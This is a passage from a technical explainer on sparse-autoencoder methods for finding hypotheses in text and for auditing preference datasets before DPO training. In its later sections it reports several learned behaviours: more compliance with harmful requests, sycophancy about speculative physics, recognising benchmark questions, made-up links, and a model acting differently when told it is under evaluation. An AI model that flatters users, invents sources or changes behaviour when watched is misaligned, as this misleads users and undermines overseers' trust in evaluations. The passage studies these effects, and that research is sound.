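where $y$ holds the outcomes of $N$ texts and $Z$ holds their feature values. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as winning the pair, a logistic loss replaces the squared error. The penalty sets most coefficients to exactly zero, and Movva and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ until 20 features remain. Because the lasso considers all the features together, it has little reason to keep two that provide the same information. Ranking features by their individual correlations would keep both.

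One feature had high values on a dog-rescue headline ending in "What They Found Was A Big Surprise" and on a headline about a girl who "Stunned People From Around The World". It had low values on "The Cable Package You Chose To Use Might All Be An Elaborate Illusion". The explainer, GPT-4o, receives ten headlines with high values and ten with low values, and outputs a property that only the high-value headlines share. The label for this feature was "mentions being surprised or shocked".

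GPT-4o proposes three labels for each feature, using different samples of headlines. GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper model, then judges whether each label fits 100 texts where the feature has high values and 100 where it has low values. HypotheSAEs keeps the label with the highest F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the feature is strongly active when the property is present) and recall (how often the property is present when the feature is strongly active).

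The low-value headlines still activate the feature slightly. Movva and colleagues chose them because they are harder to tell apart from the high-value headlines than texts that don't activate the feature at all, which leads to more precise labels. But the label then describes only what separates strong from weak activation. If a feature fired on all emotional headlines, and most strongly on surprising ones, its label would probably mention only surprise.

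Finally, GPT-4o-mini reads the held-out headlines and judges whether each of the 20 labels applies. A single regression then predicts the outcome from all 20 sets of answers. A hypothesis counts as significant if its coefficient has a p-value below 0.0025, which is 0.05 divided by 20 (a Bonferroni correction). The correction doesn't need to cover all 288 features, because the search through them did not use the held-out headlines.

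The surprise hypothesis passed. Its separation score, the difference in average outcome between texts with and without the property, was 0.16, or 16 percentage points in the chance of winning. But it is a poor predictor on its own, with an AUC of 0.56, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 20 hypotheses together reached an AUC of 0.69.

Because Upworthy chose at random which headline each visitor saw, any real difference in clicks within a pair must come from the headlines. But the mention of surprise may not be the cause, since a headline that mentions surprise may also hide what the article is about or promise a video. Testing whether mentioning surprise itself affects clicks would require pairs of headlines that differ only in whether they mention it.

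### What the held-out test measures

The final regression uses GPT-4o-mini's answers about whether each headline fits the label, not the feature's own values. This protects the analyst from some explainer errors. If the feature labeled as surprise actually responds to exclamation marks, the regression still tests whether headlines that mention surprise get more clicks, so a significant result supports the hypothesis as worded.

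A bad label can predict the target variable poorly even when the feature it describes predicts it well. Movva and colleagues showed this on Yelp restaurant reviews, where the target is the reviewer's rating from one to five stars. They had GPT-4o write ten labels for each of 20 features, then compared the labels with the highest and lowest F1 for each feature. On held-out reviews, the 20 best labels together explained 76% of the variance in ratings, and the 20 worst explained 61%. For one feature, the best label was about disputes over billing or refunds, and it explained 10% of the variance by itself. The worst label for that feature, about the restaurant's attempts to respond to a complaint, explained 0.3%, which was not significant.

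They also prove a limit on how much predictive value a label can lose. Let $Z$ be 1 when the feature fires on a text and $\hat{Z}$ be 1 when the text has the property in the label. Let $S$ be the size of the separation score, ignoring its sign. For any outcome between 0 and 1,

$$S(\hat{Z}) \ge S(Z) - \delta, \qquad \delta = \frac{1 - \min(\text{precision}, \text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[\hat{Z}=0],\ \Pr[Z=0])}$$

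The denominator is close to 1 for features that rarely fire. If such a feature has a separation score of 0.40 and its label has precision and recall of 0.90, the label's separation score is at least about 0.30.

This guarantee is too weak to help with most of the headline hypotheses. The labels in the main experiments had an average F1 of 0.84. The lower of precision and recall can't exceed F1, so at that level $\delta$ would be at least 0.16, and the inequality would guarantee nothing about the label of a feature with a separation score of 0.16 or less. Fourteen of the 15 significant headline hypotheses had scores that low, so the evidence for them comes from the held-out test.

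That test depends on GPT-4o-mini labelling headlines correctly. Suppose 10% of headlines have a property, and GPT-4o-mini labels 80% of them "yes" but also labels 5% of the rest "yes". Out of 1,000 headlines, the "yes" group contains 80 that have the property and 45 that don't, so the property is present in 64% of the "yes" headlines and about 2% of the "no" headlines. If the mistakes are unrelated to clicks, a true separation of 0.16 shrinks to 0.16 × (0.64 − 0.02), or about 0.10. The analyst will underestimate the effect and may miss it altogether.

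Mistakes that correlate with the outcome can create a false finding. For example, GPT-4o-mini might be more likely to say that a review mentions rude staff if the reviewer is angry about the food. Angry reviewers give low ratings, so mentions of rude staff would seem to predict low ratings more strongly than they really do. A larger held-out set wouldn't help, because the model would make the same mistakes there. The analyst would have to compare the model's answers with people's on a sample of reviews to detect them. Movva and colleagues instruct GPT-4o-mini to answer "No" when uncertain, which should reduce false positives but may cause it to miss more real cases.

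Their measurements of how much predictive information is lost at each stage can't isolate these mistakes. On Yelp, the share of variance explained fell by 0.06 when yes-or-no answers about the labels replaced the values of the 20 selected features. Poor labels, wrong answers, or the detail lost by reducing each value to yes or no could be responsible. On the congressional speeches, there was no loss at this stage. On the headlines, the largest loss came at the start, when the SAE's features replaced the original embeddings and AUC fell by 0.08.

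### How HypotheSAEs compares with other methods

Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods. BERTopic sorts texts into topics by clustering their embeddings, and a language model names each topic. NLParam trains a small neural network to predict the outcome, uses a language model to label the network's units, and repeatedly revises the labels. HypoGeniC prompts a language model to propose hypotheses directly from examples and their outcomes, then prompts it for new ones based on the examples that the earlier hypotheses got wrong.

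Three of the tests had known answers because they used Wikipedia articles and congressional bills that people had already sorted by topic. Movva and colleagues marked a text as positive if it belonged to any of the most common topics, and each method had to identify those topics. The Wiki-5 and Bills tests had five topics to recover, and Wiki-15 had 15. The F1 scores below measure how closely GPT-4o-mini's answers about the recovered topics match the human categories on held-out texts. The next three columns show how many of 20 hypotheses were significant on each real dataset, and the last shows the cost of analysing the congressional speeches.

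| Method | Wiki-5 (F1) | Wiki-15 (F1) | Bills (F1) | Headlines | Yelp | Congress | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 15 | 15 | 15 | $1.29 |
| BERTopic | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 1 | 12 | 10 | $0.19 |
| NLParam | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 5 | 11 | 8 | $69.92 |
| HypoGeniC | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 3 | 12 | 5 | $11.02 |

The abstract claims a gain of at least 0.06 in F1 over the other methods, but this is the average lead over BERTopic across the three tests, and the lead on the bills was only 0.02. When GPT-4o compared the wording of the recovered topics with the real ones, BERTopic scored higher on the bills, with 0.88 against 0.78 for HypotheSAEs. HypotheSAEs recovered some topics almost perfectly, such as articles on episodes of *The Simpsons* (F1 of 0.92). It did worse when its label was too broad. For example, "historical battle" scored 0.36 because the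 real category covered only battles since 1800.

The claim that HypotheSAEs produces about twice as many significant findings comes from the real datasets, where 45 of its 60 hypotheses were significant, compared with 24 for NLParam, 23 for BERTopic and 20 for HypoGeniC. The advantage was large on headlines but much smaller on Yelp, where HypoGeniC's hypotheses together predicted ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs' did. But several of HypoGeniC's hypotheses, such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", nearly restated the rating. HypotheSAEs gave more specific reasons for low ratings, including food poisoning and dishonest business practices.

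The significance rule favours sets of hypotheses that don't overlap, because each one has to add predictive information to the other 19. It can also make a hypothesis look more important than it is. On the speeches, where the target variable is the speaker's party, "discusses economic growth or growth rates" was significant even though its AUC was 0.50 and its separation score was 0.01, which means that Republicans discussed economic growth more often by only one percentage point. The hypothesis helps to predict party only in combination with the others.

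Three researchers also rated the significant hypotheses for the headlines and speeches. Movva and colleagues report that, by majority vote, 24 of HypotheSAEs' 30 were helpful, 29 were interpretable and 23 were both. BERTopic came second with 7 that were both, but it had only 11 significant hypotheses, so the difference in percentages is smaller (77% against 64%). The raters judged the hypotheses themselves, so their votes don't measure how accurately GPT-4o-mini applied them.

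HypotheSAEs took 18 minutes on the speeches, while NLParam took about 15 hours and HypoGeniC almost ten, even though those two methods used 20,000 training examples instead of 114,000. Both are slow because a language model has to check hypotheses against every training example, whereas an SAE computes all its feature values for a text at once. BERTopic was faster and cheaper than HypotheSAEs. HypotheSAEs can match its cost by having GPT-4o write only one label per feature and skipping the F1 check. On the speeches, this reduced the number of significant hypotheses only from 15 to 14.

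The SAE accounts for only part of the advantage. Movva and colleagues repeated the procedure without an SAE, selecting and labelling 20 of the embedding's 1,536 dimensions. Of the resulting 60 hypotheses, 30 were significant, more than any of the three rival methods achieved. Adding the SAE hardly changed how well the hypotheses together predicted the outcome (an average of 0.717, up from 0.706), but it raised the average F1 of the labels from 0.55 to 0.84 and the number of significant hypotheses to 45. In this experiment, the SAE helped mainly by producing features that were easier to describe and overlapped less.

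Some of the hypotheses add to what earlier researchers had found in the same data. Gentzkow and colleagues had listed 300 phrases that distinguish Republican from Democratic speakers. A regression on those phrases alone predicted party with an AUC of 0.61, and adding 33 significant hypotheses from a larger run of HypotheSAEs raised the AUC to 0.74. The hypotheses can also be easier to interpret than the phrases. For example, the phrase list shows only that Democrats said "oil companies" more often, while the corresponding hypothesis is that they criticised oil companies.

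### Comparing the outputs of language models

Jiang and colleagues' toolkit uses similar steps to compare collections of text, such as answers from different language models. Its features come from the reader model's activations rather than text embeddings, so the analyst can use an existing SAE instead of training one for each dataset. The target variable is which collection a text belongs to.

For each feature, the software computes the share of documents in one collection in which the feature fires, and subtracts the share in the other collection. To find what was distinctive about Grok-4, Jiang and colleagues subtracted the highest share among the nine other models from Grok-4's share. They then relabelled the 200 features with the largest differences and asked a language model to summarise the most interesting ones in up to ten hypotheses. This summary can merge several features into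 one hypothesis, so the toolkit, unlike HypotheSAEs, does not always base a hypothesis on a single feature.

A language model then judges whether each response has each property, and the final result is the difference in how often responses are judged to have it. As with HypotheSAEs, the result depends on how a language model applies the label. On 1,000 chat prompts, Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than the other models, and invited further interaction 46 points more often. One prompt described eggs in a carton and then asked how many had left "the basket". Grok-4 pointed out that there was no basket and answered several versions of the question.

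In another comparison, telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was under evaluation made structured thinking 19 points more common and formal definitions 18 points more common on programming problems. Unlike the comparison between Grok-4 and other models, this one supports a causal claim about the prompt, because the researchers changed only the system prompt.

The judge read the same responses that the researchers had used to choose the features. A difference of 46 points across 1,000 prompts is unlikely to be due to chance, but smaller differences need testing on a fresh sample. One of these was a five-point rise in sarcasm in LLaVA-Next, a model that can read images, over Vicuna, the model it was built from.

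Jiang and colleagues built two baselines that used only language models. In both, a model reads pairs of responses to the same prompt and proposes differences. One baseline then summarises the proposals, and the other clusters them to find the most common. The SAE's hypotheses had larger judged differences on average and were more specific. They included "asking clarifying question", while the baselines tended to propose broad qualities such as "flawed reasoning". The baselines also cost two to eight times as much, partly because they must process the responses again for each new comparison, while SAE feature values can be reused.

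The toolkit also did well in tests where the researchers already knew how the texts differed. They compared film descriptions from different genres, and answers that a model had written in different tones. GPT-5 scored how well the top five features matched the known difference, giving 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 otherwise. The average score was 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones.

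In another test, Jiang and colleagues added ten artificial texts to 990 ordinary ones. The artificial texts combined properties that seldom occur together, such as Croatian and many emojis. The researchers recovered the combinations by looking for features that often fired in the same documents but had unrelated labels. A language model that read the texts directly found the combinations only sometimes, and its answers changed when the researchers reordered the texts.

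However, Goodfire, the company that trained this SAE, removed a significant portion of the features for harmful content. That may be why only 61,521 of the 65,536 features had labels. An analyst looking for undesirable behaviour in a model might therefore miss the most relevant features.

### Confounders

A hypothesis can pass a held-out test and still mislead because of a confounder, a third factor related to both the text and the outcome. In the congressional speeches, the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" predicted a Republican speaker, with a separation score of 0.30. Members use the phrase for routine business, which the majority party largely manages, and Republicans held the majority at the time. In a Congress with a Democratic majority, the same phrase might well predict a Democrat.

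Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, discuss an earlier finding that talk of national parks predicts a speaker's party. The reason is that public land is unevenly distributed across states, although the parks are not inherently a partisan issue. These invented numbers show how such a pattern can arise:

| Speeches | By Republicans | Mention parks | By Democrats | Mention parks |
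|---|---|---|---|---|
| States with large parks | 400 | 80 (20%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| Other states | 200 | 4 (2%) | 300 | 6 (2%) |
| All states | 600 | 84 (14%) | 400 | 26 (6.5%) |

Republicans mention parks twice as often overall, but within each group of states the parties mention them equally often. A held-out sample of speeches from the same Congress would show the same overall pattern, so HypotheSAEs could report it as significant.

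Xu and colleagues modify the selection step of HypotheSAEs so that researchers can name covariates, which are other variables to take into account, such as the state or the policy area. Their main method divides the texts into groups that share the same covariate values, called strata, and subtracts the stratum's average from each feature value and each outcome:

$$\tilde{z}_{i,m} = z_{i,m} - \bar{z}_m^{(g_i)}, \qquad \tilde{y}_i = y_i - \bar{y}^{(g_i)}$$

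Here $i$ is a text, $m$ is a feature and $g_i$ is the text's stratum. The lasso then selects features that predict the remaining differences in outcome. In the parks example, speeches that mention parks are no more likely to be by a Republican than other speeches from the same group of states, so the parks feature no longer helps predict the party. The method also gives more weight to texts from small strata, because large strata would otherwise dominate the selection.

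This doesn't work if an association changes direction between strata. Suppose each party criticises government spending only when it is in opposition. After a change of government the pattern reverses, and the associations from the two periods may cancel out. For such cases, Xu and colleagues propose a second method, interaction-lasso, which adds the product of each feature and each covariate as an extra predictor. This method can select a feature that predicts the outcome in one period, even if it doesn't overall.

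They tested the methods on two artificial collections of congressional bills that differed in several ways. The aim was to recover three differences within social policy, even when one collection had few bills on the subject. At the most extreme imbalance, the main method scored an F1 of 0.53, while the ordinary lasso scored 0.23, the same as a random baseline. A language model that was told the covariates and asked directly for hypotheses scored 0.08. Interaction-lasso scored only 0.21, but in a second test, where the differences changed direction over time, it was the only method that recovered them. Researchers therefore need some idea of which problem they face before they choose a method.

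Xu and colleagues also tried the methods on real congressional speeches and transcripts of mathematics lessons. Experts rated the hypotheses found by accounting for covariates as more useful than those found only by the ordinary lasso.

The adjustment works only for confounders that the analyst has thought of and measured. In the hotel example, building work might cause more complaints about noise later in training, and so more apologies. An analyst who didn't record the type of complaint would report that the assistant had become more contrite. Recording it would let the analyst compare early and late transcripts within each type. The analyst should also include the covariates in the final test, because a label may be broader than its feature and can then bring back a confounder that the selection step had removed.

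### Discovering unknown concepts and acting on known ones

Peng and colleagues defend this use of SAEs against two papers that reported negative results, both on known concepts. They point out that there are many natural ways to act on a known concept. For instance, a researcher who wants to find apologies can collect examples and train a classifier, but the researcher won't learn from that classifier that refunds were the better thing to look for. They also acknowledge that newer techniques may make SAEs more competitive on known concepts.

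They offer two successes as evidence that SAEs are better suited to discovery. One is HypotheSAEs, which several of the same researchers developed. The other is work by Lindsey and colleagues, who used a method slightly different from an SAE to study the concepts a language model uses when it completes a poem or adds numbers.

By this argument, SAEs can do poorly at classification and still do well at discovery. It doesn't show that they are the best tool for discovery, because language models can also list concepts that nobody specified. HypoGeniC does this, and ExperiGen, a 2026 system, also proposes and tests hypotheses without an SAE. A language model may miss a property that an SAE has a feature for, but it can also propose one that no feature represents.

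HypotheSAEs outperformed HypoGeniC, which is direct evidence in favour of SAEs, but the experiments used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and HypoGeniC proposed its hypotheses with GPT-4o-mini, the weaker model. A newer model that could read more examples at once might narrow the gap. To compare HypotheSAEs fairly with a system like ExperiGen, researchers would need to give both the same training texts and budget, then test their hypotheses on the same held-out texts with the same annotator and significance rule.

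## Clustering features to audit a preference dataset

HypotheSAEs can treat each feature as a separate hypothesis partly because its dictionaries are small. The dictionary for the Upworthy headlines has only 288 features, so it is unlikely to have several for different versions of surprise. Ready-made SAEs often have tens of thousands of features or more, and several of them can represent the same concept.

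### How one concept becomes many features

A larger SAE can split one feature into several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in an SAE with a million features, two in an SAE with four million, and eleven in an SAE with 34 million. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) explains how the sparsity penalty can encourage narrow features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could have six features, one for each colour and each shape, and two of them would fire on a blue square. A larger SAE could have nine features, one for each combination, and only one would fire, so the penalty favours the larger SAE even though it has no single feature for blue.

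Splitting makes trends harder to detect. Suppose blue objects appear in 30% of 1,000 early texts and 36% of 1,000 late ones. A feature for blue would show a difference of 2.9 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Separate features for blue squares, circles and triangles might each rise from 10% to 12%. Each difference would be only 1.4 standard errors, and an analyst would probably dismiss it. If no text contains more than one of these objects, adding the counts for the three features recovers the original trend.

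A smaller SAE would reduce the splitting, but it would also miss some concepts. Leask and colleagues compared two SAEs for GPT-2 small, with 768 and 1,536 features. The larger SAE had 657 features with no close counterpart in the smaller one, including a feature that fires on "make sure". Where that feature fired, the smaller SAE's reconstruction error rose about twice as much as the larger one's.

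An analyst can't rely on labels to sort out the fragments. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, found five features about coffee in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. For each, they chose ten words or phrases that fitted its description, such as "WiFi" for café culture, and measured how strongly all five features activated on them. They rescaled the activations to compare the features.

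| Words chosen to fit | Score of the intended feature | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | 0.48 | 3.38 (coffee-related experiences) |
| Coffee and related terms | 2.02 | 2.02 (the intended feature) |
| Coffee-related experiences | 0.86 | 1.81 (cafés and coffee culture) |
| Cafés and coffee culture | 4.18 | 4.18 (the intended feature) |
| Coffee and its cultural significance | 1.09 | 4.16 (coffee and related terms) |

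Only two of the five sets of words got the strongest response from their intended feature, and random guessing would get one right on average. The five features do differ, but not in the ways their descriptions suggest. For example, the wine-and-coffee feature didn't fire on the word "coffee" alone. It fired after "cup of" and "drank", even in "cup of poison", so a list of words and short phrases was a poor test of it.

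### From preference pairs to clusters

An analyst can group features by when they fire instead of relying on labels. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) do this to predict what a preference dataset will teach a model. Each example in such a dataset has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. Developers often train on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. The model may learn any property that tends to differ between the two, whether or not the developers wanted it to.

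The researchers studied Dolci, an open dataset with about 260,000 preference pairs. They first used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's separate collection of example answers. They then trained an SAE with about 65,000 features on the resulting model. This is the model that will undergo DPO, so the SAE's features should reflect concepts that the model already represents.

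For each example $i$ and feature $g$, they pool the token values separately over the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response, using either the maximum or the share of tokens on which the feature fires. They then subtract the rejected response's value from the chosen response's to get $D_{i,g}$, which is positive when the feature is more active in the chosen response.

To cluster the features, they first drop those that fire on fewer than 200 examples, then standardise each remaining feature's values on a sample of 30,000 examples. Singular value decomposition compresses each feature's 30,000 values into an embedding of 128 numbers that preserves the main patterns. The k-means algorithm then sorts the embeddings into $k$ clusters. It starts with $k$ centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its assigned embeddings, and repeats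 the last two steps.

Bhalla and colleagues cluster prompt features and response-difference features separately. They count two prompt features as close if they tend to fire on the same prompts, and two response features as close if their chosen-minus-rejected differences rise and fall together across the examples. Every feature goes into exactly one cluster, even if it fits several or none.

For each example, the score of a response cluster $R_m$ is the average standardised difference of its features. If the cluster has $G$ features, the score is

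$$u_{i,m} = \frac{t_{i,1} + t_{i,2} + \cdots + t_{i,G}}{G}, \qquad t_{i,g} = \frac{D_{i,g} - \mu_g}{\sigma_g}$$

Here $t_{i,g}$ is the standardised difference, and $\mu_g$ and $\sigma_g$ are the mean and standard deviation of feature $g$'s difference over the whole dataset. Suppose the hotel chain has collected preference pairs of its own, and one response cluster contains the three features from the earlier example. These are invented values for one pair:

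| Feature | Chosen minus rejected | Dataset mean | Standard deviation | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal apologies | 6 | 0 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Acknowledging a complaint | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Offering to make amends | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |

The cluster's score for this pair is (2.0 + 1.0 + 0.5)/3, or about 1.17.

Prompt clusters get a simpler score, such as the share of their features that fire on the prompt. Bhalla and colleagues take the prompts that score highest for a prompt cluster $A_k$ and compare their average response score with the average for all other examples:

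$$\Delta_{k,m} = \bar{u}_{\text{in}} - \bar{u}_{\text{out}}, \qquad z_{k,m} = \frac{\Delta_{k,m}}{\sqrt{s_{\text{in}}^2/n_{\text{in}} + s_{\text{out}}^2/n_{\text{out}}}}$$

The second quantity is a two-sample test statistic, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores in each group and $n$ is the number of examples. Suppose the hotel has 10,000 pairs and selects the 400 prompts that score highest for complaints about noise. Their average score for the contrite cluster is 0.24, the average for the other 9,600 is −0.01, and both standard deviations are 0.5. The difference is 0.25, or half a standard deviation, and $z$ is about 9.8. With a tenth as many examples in each group, the difference would be the same, but $z$ would fall to 3.1. A large $z$ can come from a small effect in a large dataset, which is why Bhalla and colleagues also report the difference measured in standard deviations.

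The hypothesis is that the preference data trains the model to apologise more when guests complain about noise. A negative score is harder to interpret because it is relative to the rest of the dataset. Bhalla and colleagues describe it as a sign that chosen responses suppress the features. But if chosen responses generally contain many more apologies than rejected ones, and only slightly more when guests complain about noise, the score for noise complaints will be negative even though the data still favours apologies there.

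A second version of the pipeline starts from the responses. It uses 814 clusters of features that tend to fire on the same texts to sort the preference pairs into 512 groups whose responses have similar features. The sorting ignores which response won, so two pairs that each contain a refusal and an answer to a violent request can share a group even if the refusal won in only one of them. The researchers can then measure which kind of response usually wins in a group without the grouping predetermining the result. They compare each group, which typically has about 400 examples, with the rest of a pool of 246,849.

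The 512 groups and 814 clusters allow up to 416,768 comparisons. Bhalla and colleagues don't describe a correction for multiple comparisons in either version. In the second, they keep only comparisons whose effects have the same sign in both halves of the data, but a comparison with no real effect would pass half the time. Their default ranking, by the smaller of the two effects, offers more protection. They also split the data by odd and even rows, so examples built from the same template can appear in both halves. They treat the ranked results as candidate hypotheses, and these checks can't support much more than that.

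### Predicting what DPO will change

Bhalla and colleagues then trained the model on Dolci with DPO and compared its answers to Dolci prompts before and after. The predicted changes in cluster activity accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual changes for the version that starts from responses, and 58% for the version that starts from prompts. They expected this difference because a prompt cluster often covers only about 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to change the model noticeably.

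These figures are good evidence that differences between chosen and rejected responses predict which features DPO will strengthen, at least on the same kinds of prompt. They don't test the labels, because the comparison uses only activations. To show that grouping helped, we would also need the same figures for single features and for random groups of the same sizes.

*What's in my human feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which Bhalla and colleagues cite as similar earlier work, also uses SAEs to describe preference data. HypotheSAEs, which does not group features, would suit such data too, since a preference pair has the same structure as a pair of headlines. But if a concept has split into five features that fire in different contexts, each may be too weak for the lasso to select, whereas a cluster can add their signals together. HypotheSAEs reduces this risk by using small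 dictionaries. Its final test also uses the label instead of the feature, so it can catch instances that the selected feature missed.

Some of the predictions about Dolci were more specific. The version that starts from responses identified many examples in which the chosen response complied with an unsafe request. After DPO, the model did comply with harmful requests more often on standard benchmarks, but it also refused harmless ones less often. A dataset that discouraged refusals in general could have produced both results, so the benchmarks don't show that the unsafe examples were responsible.

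The version that starts from prompts led to four narrower hypotheses: that DPO would make the model more willing to write fan fiction on taboo subjects, more sycophantic about speculative physics, better at recognising which benchmark a question came from, and more likely to add links when discussing sensitive topics. All four behaviours increased after DPO, and the researchers found that the links were almost always made up. For the fan fiction and the physics, they wrote new prompts based on the clusters and had GPT-5.5 rate the answers, so these two tests went beyond the training examples. But they present the four results as some of their most interesting and egregious findings, and we can't infer from four successes chosen this way what share of the ranked hypotheses would hold.

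### Changing what the model learns

An increase after DPO doesn't show which examples caused it. To find out, researchers have to change the training. Bhalla and colleagues treat the reward as a sum of contributions from separate concepts, and try to remove the contribution of one unwanted concept $u$ in four ways:

- Data filtering removes examples, or individual tokens, that express the concept.
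- Reward shaping subtracts a multiple of the concept's score $s_u$ from the reward $r$ for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, giving $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda s_u(x,y)$.
- Inoculation prompting adds a request for the concept to the training prompts. The model can then attribute the concept to the request, which is absent when people use the model.
- Activation steering adds the concept's direction to the model's activations during training, so the model has less need to learn the concept itself.

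They first tested these methods on traits they had planted in the data. For about 5% of the prompts in the SFT data, they rewrote the answers to express a trait, such as cheerfulness, overconfidence or constant mentions of goblins. For about 5% of the preference prompts, or 13,680 pairs, they generated a chosen response with the trait and a neutral rejected one. The model learned the traits, and on one set of tasks, half its answers mentioned goblins. All four methods reduced the traits, but filtering tokens worked less reliably for diffuse traits like overconfidence than for goblin mentions, which depend on particular words.

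This experiment tests the interventions but not the clustering. The researchers already knew which traits they had planted, and they computed each trait's direction by subtracting the model's average activation on neutral responses from its average on a separate set of responses with the trait. To test the clustering, someone who didn't know the traits could run it on the altered dataset and see whether goblins appeared near the top of the list.

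Removing naturally occurring properties was harder. DPO on Dolci makes the model use more bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal rules and dashes. Bhalla and colleagues targeted one of these at a time and counted all of them by searching for the characters, so they didn't need a language model to judge the results. Token filtering and reward shaping worked best overall, but they usually reduced the other kinds of formatting too. Methods based on SAE features were more precise but reduced the targeted formatting less. The researchers suggest that splitting explains both results. If one feature responds to bold text in Markdown and another to bold text in LaTeX, suppressing the first affects little else but leaves bold text in LaTeX unchanged. An analyst would have to suppress the whole family of features to remove bold text completely.

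Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, reward shaping was the only method tested that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. A larger weight $\lambda$ could raise refusals of harmful requests above their level before DPO. This shows that developers can control refusals during training, but it doesn't show that the examples in a particular cluster had reduced refusals.

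Data filtering comes closest to testing whether a cluster causes a behavior, because it removes the suspected examples. When Bhalla and colleagues filtered out the taboo fan fiction with a text search, DPO still made the model somewhat more willing to write it. The search may have missed some examples, but they suggest that other creative writing in the preference data could have strengthened a tendency the model already had, since the SFT data contained a much larger cluster of such stories. The taboo preference examples may have correctly indicated what the model would learn without being the main cause.

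For each of the four narrow behaviours, Bhalla and colleagues report the result of whichever intervention worked best. All four behaviours decreased on average, but the decrease was statistically significant only for the made-up links. They attribute the lack of significance elsewhere to their assumption that concepts contribute independently to the reward. Sycophancy about physics is connected to sycophancy in general, and the model already scored high on general tests of sycophancy before DPO. Even strong reward shaping only brought its sycophancy back to about the pre-DPO level.

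### Measures of similarity

Bhalla and colleagues group features by their activity, but there are other measures of similarity, and they can produce different groups.

One option is to compare the directions the SAE's decoder assigns to the features. Leask and colleagues use cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It takes little compute because it doesn't require running any text through the model. For pairs of features with a cosine similarity above 0.5 in their two smallest SAEs, it accounted for 87% of the variation in how similarly the features fired.

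This measure becomes unreliable when the features come from different layers, because each SAE learns its directions from a different set of activations. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) instead represents each feature by the tokens on which it fires most strongly. The method takes the model's activations on those tokens in a shared space and calculates how far one feature's set would have to move to match the other's. Two features can be close by this distance even if they never fire on the same token. But because the method uses only the strongest activations, it can miss differences in what the features respond to more weakly.

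Measures of co-activation, which compare when features fire, depend on the length of text over which they are computed. Leask and colleagues mention a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as characters, that splits into separate features in a larger SAE, including one for letters and one for digits. These two would rarely fire on the same token but often in the same document. Features for bold text in Markdown and in LaTeX would rarely fire even in the same document, so co-activation would tend to separate them although they represent the same kind of formatting.

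To build their 814 clusters, Bhalla and colleagues measure co-activation by mutual information, which is how much we learn about whether one feature fires from knowing whether another does. This measure doesn't distinguish features that tend to fire together from features that tend to fire on different texts. If two features each fire on half the texts but never on the same one, their mutual information is as high as if they always fired together. This matters less for rare features, which would seldom fire together by chance anyway.

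Features can also be similar in their effects on the model's output. In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) add a feature's direction to the activations of Gemma-2-2B while it writes 896 short texts. They run those texts through the SAE and record how much each feature's average activation differs from its average on ordinary output. The result can be hard to interpret, because features that fire on almost anything sometimes change the most.

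Features are easiest to group by label, since a language model can sort a list of labels with a prompt. But features with the same label don't always belong together. Ronge and colleagues found three features in different layers of Llama 3.1 labeled "references to coffee". They fired differently on the same text about coffee and had different effects on the model's output. The one in layer 29 fired on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin".

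All these measures compare whole features. Leask and colleagues also tried breaking features into parts with a meta-SAE, a second SAE trained on the decoder directions of the first. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 entries, was trained on the directions of 49,152 GPT-2 features, and represented each feature as a combination of about four entries on average. The entries for an Albert Einstein feature included scientists, famous people, German, and words beginning with a capital E. A feature can therefore belong to several families at once, which k-means doesn't allow.

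To test the decompositions, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the labels of the entries that made up a feature and asked it to pick that feature's label from five options. It picked correctly for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with 20% for guessing. But the four wrong options were labels of random features, which made the task easier. Knowing that a feature's parts include "scientists" and "German" would help much less if one of the wrong options were Max Planck. The meta-SAE also accounted for only 55% of the variation in the decoder directions, so the families leave out much of what distinguishes one feature from another.

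### What would make a grouping correct

Chalnev and colleagues give an example, which they describe as cherry-picked, of a feature whose activity and effect suggest different groups. It fires on a month name that follows a day, as in "1st of January", but adding its direction makes the model write the digits of years. If an analyst also had a feature for month names in general and one for the last digit of a year, the right grouping would depend on the measure used. The first feature belongs with month names if features are grouped by the tokens on which they fire, but with year digits if they are grouped by their effect on the output. All three might belong together if they are grouped by the documents in which they fire, because full dates contain both months and years.

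A feature's activity is a better guide than its effect for an analyst who uses a reader model to describe texts. A rise in the first feature means that the texts mention more days and months, and a label about years would be wrong if those dates didn't include a year. The effect matters more to a developer who wants to change what the model writes.

Even groups based on activity can suit some questions but not others. Suppose the hotel assistant switches from "we sincerely regret" to "so sorry about that", so one apology feature becomes less active and another becomes more active by the same amount. Their average stays the same, which is correct if the analyst wants to know whether the assistant apologises more often. But the average hides the change in tone, which the individual features would have shown.

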